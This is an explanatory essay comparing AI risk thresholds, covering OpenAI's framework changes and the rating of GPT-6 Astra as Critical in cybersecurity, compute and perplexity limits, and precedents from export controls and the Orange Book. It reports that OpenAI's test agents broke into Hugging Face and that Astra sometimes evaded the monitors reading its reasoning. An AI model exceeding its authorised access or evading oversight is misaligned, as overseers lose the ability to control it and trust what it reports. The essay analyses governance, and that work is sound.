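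In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also put the question to o3, one of OpenAI's own models. Its answer described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least a research category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but Mowshowitz has a good point about the top of the old scale. A model that is as persuasive as a newspaper column will not kill thousands of people, but one at the old critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, an ability OpenAI itself had described as a weapon for controlling states.

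In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the company has two sets of levels, and only the one it wrote for legal purposes covers manipulation.

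The 2025 rewrite also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could help. Before adjusting them, it has to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This last condition requires very little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception.

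### One model under both versions

Imagine a new chatbot with three worrying abilities. The two versions of the framework would treat it like this:

| Ability | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| It can help a biology student make a known pathogen. Testers sometimes get past its refusals, but OpenAI monitors users and quickly bans offenders. | High after safeguards, so no release | High, so OpenAI can release it if it judges the safeguards sufficient |
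| It is as persuasive as the leader of a national movement, and safeguards have not changed this. | High after safeguards, so no release | No grade |
| It more than doubles the speed of professional hackers. | Medium, so release is allowed | Probably below High, so no safeguards required |

OpenAI would have two separate reasons to hold the chatbot back under the 2023 version, its biological risk and its persuasion risk. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could release the chatbot as soon as the company's leaders accepted the biological safeguards. That may well be a better decision for biology, because making a pathogen takes long enough for monitoring to catch some offenders. But OpenAI no longer grades persuasion risk, although the danger is the same.

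### High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with ASL-3 in May 2025.

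In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it published its evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test's material might have been in Astra's training data.
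- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text on the way. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

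A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2023 version required exploits "across all software projects", which no amount of testing could confirm. OpenAI made the condition easier to apply by weakening it, but someone still has to decide how many systems are enough. The published evidence strongly suggests that Astra can break into well-protected software, but it is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems.

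The other condition is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI kept this condition from 2023 but gives less detail about it in its examples.

### What OpenAI had to do at Critical

For Critical models, the framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The April 2025 version lists security controls for High models in detail but has no such list for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

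Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The update was not ready two weeks later, so OpenAI rated Astra by the April 2025 definitions.

OpenAI slowed some of its work after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back one large training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. That month it also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds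 about 20% to computing needs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI paused only part of its development. It can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it declared Astra Critical, four days after restarting the large run. But it wrote those safeguards for the model it was about to release, and its framework had set no Critical standard in advance that outsiders could check them against. Anthropic had faced the same problem with ASL-4, and removed the level before defining it.

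OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers provide further protection, and OpenAI at first planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to.

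Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have needed to show that Astra scored only medium with its safeguards in place. That might have been possible for a very restricted release, since the rules counted limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard. It would have been much harder for a general release, because the model complied with about one in twelve of those prompts before the classifiers were applied.

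### The UK test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, later found evidence for the second condition. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than an earlier one, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. The models had to find a route without human help, and AISI switched off their cyber safeguards for the test.

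GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

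AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. This is a rare case in which the line between two levels matches a clear difference on an outside body's test. However, no security team was watching the network, and alert staff at a company might have caught the models. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra's safeguards switched on.

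The Astra models saturated Zero Energy as soon as AISI tested them on it. No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended network, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed that network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network in 3 of 10. Those scores left room for stronger models to do better, while Zero Energy leaves almost none. OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical.

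### Google DeepMind's separate levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" separately for each danger rather than on one general scale. Each level describes an ability that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. In the 2024 version, one was a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented computers. Another was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security.

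A model therefore has no overall level. OpenAI also grades each category separately, but it uses the same two level names in all of them, which suggests that High in biology is about as serious as High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's names don't suggest this, but a name like "Cyber uplift level 1" means little to someone who hasn't read the definition.

Google DeepMind has revised its list of dangers while keeping this structure. In February 2025 it recommended a degree of security against theft for each critical level and added a section on models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped grading persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to models that it uses only internally, if they could greatly accelerate AI research.

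Google DeepMind's tests include "alert thresholds", which it sets below the critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level but had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done months earlier. An alert gives the public some of the warning that OpenAI's medium level used to provide. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro got the same result in cybersecurity, so the alert doesn't show how much closer the newer model was to the critical level.

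### Can the companies' levels be compared?

Automated AI research is a good domain for a comparison, because all three companies have a threshold for it and each threshold involves a pace of progress:

| Company and level | Required speedup | Compared with | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As if every researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Its researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
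| OpenAI, Critical | Five times as fast for several months, or a superhuman AI researcher | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until it has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | Twice as fast, or models that could replace all its researchers | Its fastest extended progress without significant help from AI | Security projects, monitoring and reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Substantially faster, for example twice as fast | Progress from 2020 to 2024 | Stronger security and a review of the risk |

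If automated research let all three companies improve their models three times as fast as in any of these earlier periods, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have crossed their thresholds. OpenAI would probably be at High, but it would be well short of Critical unless it also had a superhuman AI researcher. The word "critical" adds to the confusion, because Google DeepMind's critical capability level is set at less than half the pace OpenAI requires for Critical.

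The names therefore can't be compared directly, and the definitions only roughly. Anthropic has declared its threshold met, and METR put Anthropic's pace at about double. If OpenAI had reported the same pace and no superhuman researcher, it would not have had to halt anything. A reader who knew only that one company had crossed its research threshold and the other had not might conclude that the first company's models were more dangerous.

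The levels also carry different duties. On paper, only OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to stop development. A company that must stop development at a threshold has a reason to set that threshold high, so a high threshold doesn't necessarily mean the company is less cautious.

Giving different companies' models the same test avoids some of these problems. AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models. If it uses Zero Energy, the results would show which of them can break into the same network under the same conditions. Each company would still decide which of its levels that ability belongs to.

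## Thresholds set by a single number

OpenAI's evidence on Astra left open how many broken systems count as "many". A numerical threshold avoids that kind of dispute. If a law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two officials who know a model's total will agree on whether the law covers it. They can still disagree about whether the threshold is right, and the right threshold can change as technology improves. US export officials dealt with this problem for fifteen years when they controlled supercomputer exports.

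### Export limits for supercomputers

From 1991, US officials rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated the rating from a machine's specifications, without having to run a program on it. The United States and Japan at first treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. They raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. American companies could sell freely to close allies and hardly at all to countries such as Iran. Most of the argument was about the third tier, some 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia. A company needed a licence to sell machines there above these limits:

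| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and all five increases came in the last two and a half.

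Even so, the rules did not keep up with the computers on sale to the public. Congress had required companies to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and had given itself six months to review any increase in that figure. President Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, but it could not take effect until January 2000. Before it did, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices that exceeded the threshold still in force. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine. In 2000, Japan's trade ministry applied export controls to a games console, the PlayStation 2.

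The White House justified the increases by arguing that it could not control machines that companies around the world were selling in large numbers. Wide availability is a good reason to stop controlling a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine has become harmless. A weapons designer whose simulation needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed that much in 2002, when the limit was nineteen times that figure. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, similarly found in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls* (2002) that the President's case for the last increase did not properly assess military uses or the effect on national security.

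GAO had raised a more basic problem two years earlier, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). A buyer could link many ordinary computers, each under the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a controlled machine. Changing the limit would not have fixed this, because MTOPS measured each exported machine and not the cluster a buyer could build from several of them.

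In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". Officials took the number of high-precision operations a machine could perform each second, in trillions, and multiplied it by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialised supercomputers used, or by 0.3 for ordinary ones. The new limit for the third tier was 0.75. At a peak speed of one trillion operations per second, a vector machine scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while a machine built from ordinary chips scored 0.3 and did not.

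This was a replacement rather than a revision, because no fixed rate converts one measure into the other. But anyone with a machine's specifications could calculate its new score in minutes, which nobody can do with OpenAI's old and new levels.

### Counting the operations in a training run

MTOPS measured how fast a machine could work. The thresholds for AI instead count the total number of operations that go into training a model, usually in FLOP. Four sets of rules have used such a count:

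- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. It set a lower line, 10²³, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.
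- California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.
- New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. Models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a typical language model does about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

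training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each. The smaller has 70 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Meta trained the larger, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

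For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the larger Llama model's total. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat that Llama model on most of the company's tests. The two models came out within five months of each other, but only the Llama model exceeded the European regulatory threshold.

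### How the count drifts away from capability

When Biden signed his order, no publicly known model was above 10²⁶ FLOP, and only a few were above 10²⁵. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected on these grounds to a draft federal bill that would class models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He warned that it would eventually cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

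Better algorithms cause the opposite error by letting a capable model stay below the line. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate held for the three years after Biden's order, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ by October 2026 (6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times less). The rate is an average over models that companies have built, so it may not hold for every ability or over such a large range. But even if the compute needed only halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the European line in about three and a half years.

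Companies can improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer. A threshold for training compute doesn't include the computation used for this reasoning. A customer who pays for an hour of reasoning may get a much better answer than one who pays for ten seconds, though both use the same model with the same legal status.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose a large model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers, which takes about 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If training the small model on them takes another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 2.8 × 10²⁴. The small model stays well below the thresholds even under the EU's rules, which count the compute used to produce synthetic training data. To address this problem, the bill New York's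 legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

In December 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Outsiders had assumed much higher totals. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the training that follows a model's first stage. A commenter there points out that because Anthropic said only "most," the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that threshold.

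Under California's definition, those smaller Claude models are not frontier models, whatever they can do. If Anthropic has trained any model above 10²⁶, it would still have duties as a company, but it would not have to publish a report on each new model below that threshold. backslashN also worries about proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a cluster too small for inspectors to notice might be enough to train a dangerous model.

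### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but would use evaluations of those models to decide which safeguards they need. A company can calculate training compute before it trains a model, the calculation costs almost nothing, and outsiders can check it to some extent. No test of dangerous abilities has all of these advantages.

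Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to pick out the right models.

Treating the threshold as a first filter answers the objection that it catches harmless models better than the objection that it misses dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model loses some time on paperwork before an evaluation clears it, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never evaluated. The threshold therefore needs to be low enough to miss very little, and regulators need a way to add models that fall below it. The EU meets both conditions. Its threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer above the threshold can also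 try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. California's threshold is part of a definition, so officials cannot add a capable model below it or exempt a harmless one above it.

### Who can change the number

The drafters of these laws expected the numbers to go out of date, and gave different people the job of changing them:

| Law | Line | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | The Secretary of Commerce could set new technical conditions without asking Congress |
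| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A state department recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The legislature, by amending the law |

The American order had the quickest procedure for changing its threshold, but it was also the easiest to abolish, and Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had made any change. The European procedure seems best suited to a threshold that goes out of date, because officials can act within months and elected politicians can stop them. It also specifies what the Commission should look for, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

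California's first review of the law is conveniently timed, weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The legislature may also want to reopen the law because OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). But to cover the Claude models that fall below the threshold, lawmakers would have to lower it, which would also bring in many older and weaker models. Export officials never faced this choice, because they only had to decide how fast to raise their limits.

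A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid some of the work of updating it. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. However, regulators can apply this rule only if they know how much compute the largest run used, and companies rarely publish that. The rule would also stop covering a model once someone else trained a large enough one, even though the first model would be as dangerous as before.

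### Measuring task length instead

Regulators could avoid the drift between compute and capability by measuring capability directly, but a threshold based on an ordinary test wouldn't last, because tests saturate as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has memorized the wrong answers. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

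In March 2025, METR published a measure with no fixed maximum. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt each task, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length:

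| Time the task takes a person | Model's odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A model might have a horizon of one hour at an 80% success rate, but the same results would give a different horizon at another rate, so a law that used the measure would have to specify the rate.

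A model's horizon describes how long a person would need for a task, but people often take it for the time that the model can work unattended. Anthropic corrects this misreading in a passage reposted by Ftrain. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, but in Anthropic's coding tool, 99.9% of the stretches of work between a user's messages lasted less than about 42 minutes. The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* adds that longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge. A model could therefore get a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting any better at staying on course through a long job.

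Time horizons have no maximum, but the longest one METR can measure depends on its set of tasks. Its first set had few tasks that took people more than eight hours, so in early 2026 it issued version 1.1 with more of them and re-estimated earlier models' horizons, which kept old and new models comparable. Within months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. By November METR had built harder tasks, and public models were reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on them.

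A result of "at least 16 hours" would be enough to show that a model had crossed a 10-hour limit, but not that it was still below a 40-hour limit, which a developer who wants to release the model would need to establish. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes this as a general problem. Evaluators need tasks that models fail, and each hard task takes time to write and takes skilled people days to complete.

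Even with enough tasks, the scores may rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Hours seem easier to compare, since eight is twice four, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* converts the time horizon to a logarithm before studying the trend, which makes the step from one hour to two as large as the step from eight to sixteen. Different measures also give different rates of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its own index, which combines many tests, started rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's measure sped up by 40% that October.

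A simple limit such as "no model above 40 hours" requires only that models can be put in order, but any rule about how fast models may improve also depends on the distances between their scores.

### Limits based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts text and can be calculated without giving the model any tasks.

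To calculate perplexity, testers show a model an unseen text one token at a time and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. The average, 1.21, is the log-perplexity, usually called the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens.

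OpenAI's figures show small differences in log-perplexity between model generations. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%. His forecast extrapolates from a trend, and the definition of perplexity doesn't link any value to a particular ability.

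Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, since a model that predicts text better has lower perplexity however little compute it took to train. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

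But perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and can improve it greatly with almost no change in perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously over nearly three years.

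Anthropic's chief science officer made this his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss alone a poor basis for a limit. Faisal gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
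|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability, but that a model with a high loss may still have much more ability than that.

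He also expects companies to respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could make those models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the worry that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and modelled each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models of this kind (confidence interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might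 well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably move people and chips to the later stages. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity is infinite. The model would pass any limit and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but would find it harder to decide whether a company that changes how it splits text into tokens, or trains its model to predict several tokens together, is cheating or doing ordinary research.

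Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. This looks like the easiest of the problems to solve. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create a shared set of texts, and Ivanov did something similar when he tested all 19 models on texts from after their training and corrected for their different tokenizers.

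Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't use in pretraining while the limit was in force, and could then apply them all at once. They still favour the proposal, because the delay is valuable in itself and a first shared limit could be amended. That is reasonable if developers treat the limit as one part of a larger agreement rather than as sufficient, since o3 shows that they could still make large capability gains without exceeding it.

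Kaplan would combine three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures. The capability score would catch a model like o3, but it relies on tests that saturate, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how uncertain the estimate of acceleration can be. Developers would also have to agree in advance what to do if a model scored below the capability limit but could evade its monitors.

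## Computer security ratings: the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI keeps three measurements separate. By contrast, the US Department of Defense began grading the security of commercial computers on a single scale in 1983. Each grade combined a set of protections with the evidence that they worked. European governments separated the protections from the evidence in 1991, much as Anthropic later separated its capability thresholds from its safeguard standards.

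The US Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold secrets while people without clearance used them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 1970 that no computer of the time could do this safely. The department funded prototypes for most of the decade, then decided to evaluate commercial products instead, hoping that manufacturers would build in the protections to earn a good rating.

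### The seven classes

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) became known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The first version appeared in August 1983, and the 1985 revision became a standard for the whole department. "Assurance" is its term for grounds to believe that the protections work. In paraphrase, the classes are:

| Class | Protections | Assurance |
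|---|---|---|
| D | Too few for a higher class, or too little assurance | Evaluators examined the system and it failed |
| C1 | Passwords, and users can restrict access to their files | Tests find no obvious way round the protections |
| C2 | Also logs each person's actions and clears old data before reusing the space | Tests also look for obvious flaws that expose data or logs |
| B1 | Also labels users and files by secrecy and enforces rules based on the labels | The maker describes the rules informally and removes flaws found in tests |
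| B2 | Applies the rules to everything users can reach, and deals with hidden channels | A formal model of the rules and strict control of changes |
| B3 | Also lets users list people who may not open a file | Security code that is separate from the rest and simple enough to analyse |
| A1 | Nothing more | Formal verification that the design follows the model |

At B1, a program may read a file only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's label, and it may write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as the program's clearance. The second rule stops a program with Top Secret clearance from writing to a Secret file. Without it, a malicious program could copy Top Secret text somewhere less trusted people could read it.

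### Why the classes were fixed

Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its drafters disagreed about whether to have fixed classes at all. A report from the research organisation MITRE proposed that developers choose protections and assurance separately for each application. Roger Schell, deputy director of the government centre responsible for the criteria, replied that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed a list of products in a strict order.

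Schell won the argument. The Orange Book took its letters and numbers from bond ratings and gave the number 1 to the weakest class under each letter, so that nobody could later add an easier class below B1.

Procurement officers did use the order of the ratings, though not always as Schell had hoped. Many contracts required A1, including some for systems where Schaefer thought B1 was enough. At least one required A2, a class the authors had dropped before publication because nobody could yet meet it. One officer refused to let the Air Force require B2 because only the Multics operating system had that rating, so the requirement would have excluded every competitor.

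### Where the classes stopped fitting

The classes suited a stand-alone, shared computer that had to keep data secret. They covered other aspects of security much less thoroughly. Schaefer had to defend the lack of explicit requirements against denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unusable without reading its data.

Combining protections and assurance also produced some strange grades. KVM/370, which made one IBM mainframe behave like several separate computers, met A1's requirements for structure and formal verification. But its security code could not identify which person was using each simulated computer, so it could not meet even C1's requirement to control access by individual. Schaefer writes that it would have received a D despite its strong assurance.

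Networks were even harder. In 1987 the National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, issued an "interpretation" of the Orange Book for networks. According to an excerpt reproduced by Novell, the original requirements "apply as written" unless otherwise stated. Schaefer and several colleagues had opposed publishing the interpretation because much less was known about building secure networks than secure operating systems.

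The label rules also made ordinary communication difficult. Lipner cites a naval experiment with secure email in which a system based on such rules was almost unusable. Under the rule on writing, for example, someone working at Secret can't send an unclassified reply.

Most customers did not want labels. The centre had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up, but of the 76 evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. In 1987 the government lowered its aim by requiring C2 for agencies that handled national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Schaefer recalls that even the centre's director and most of its office chiefs would not use the products on its list.

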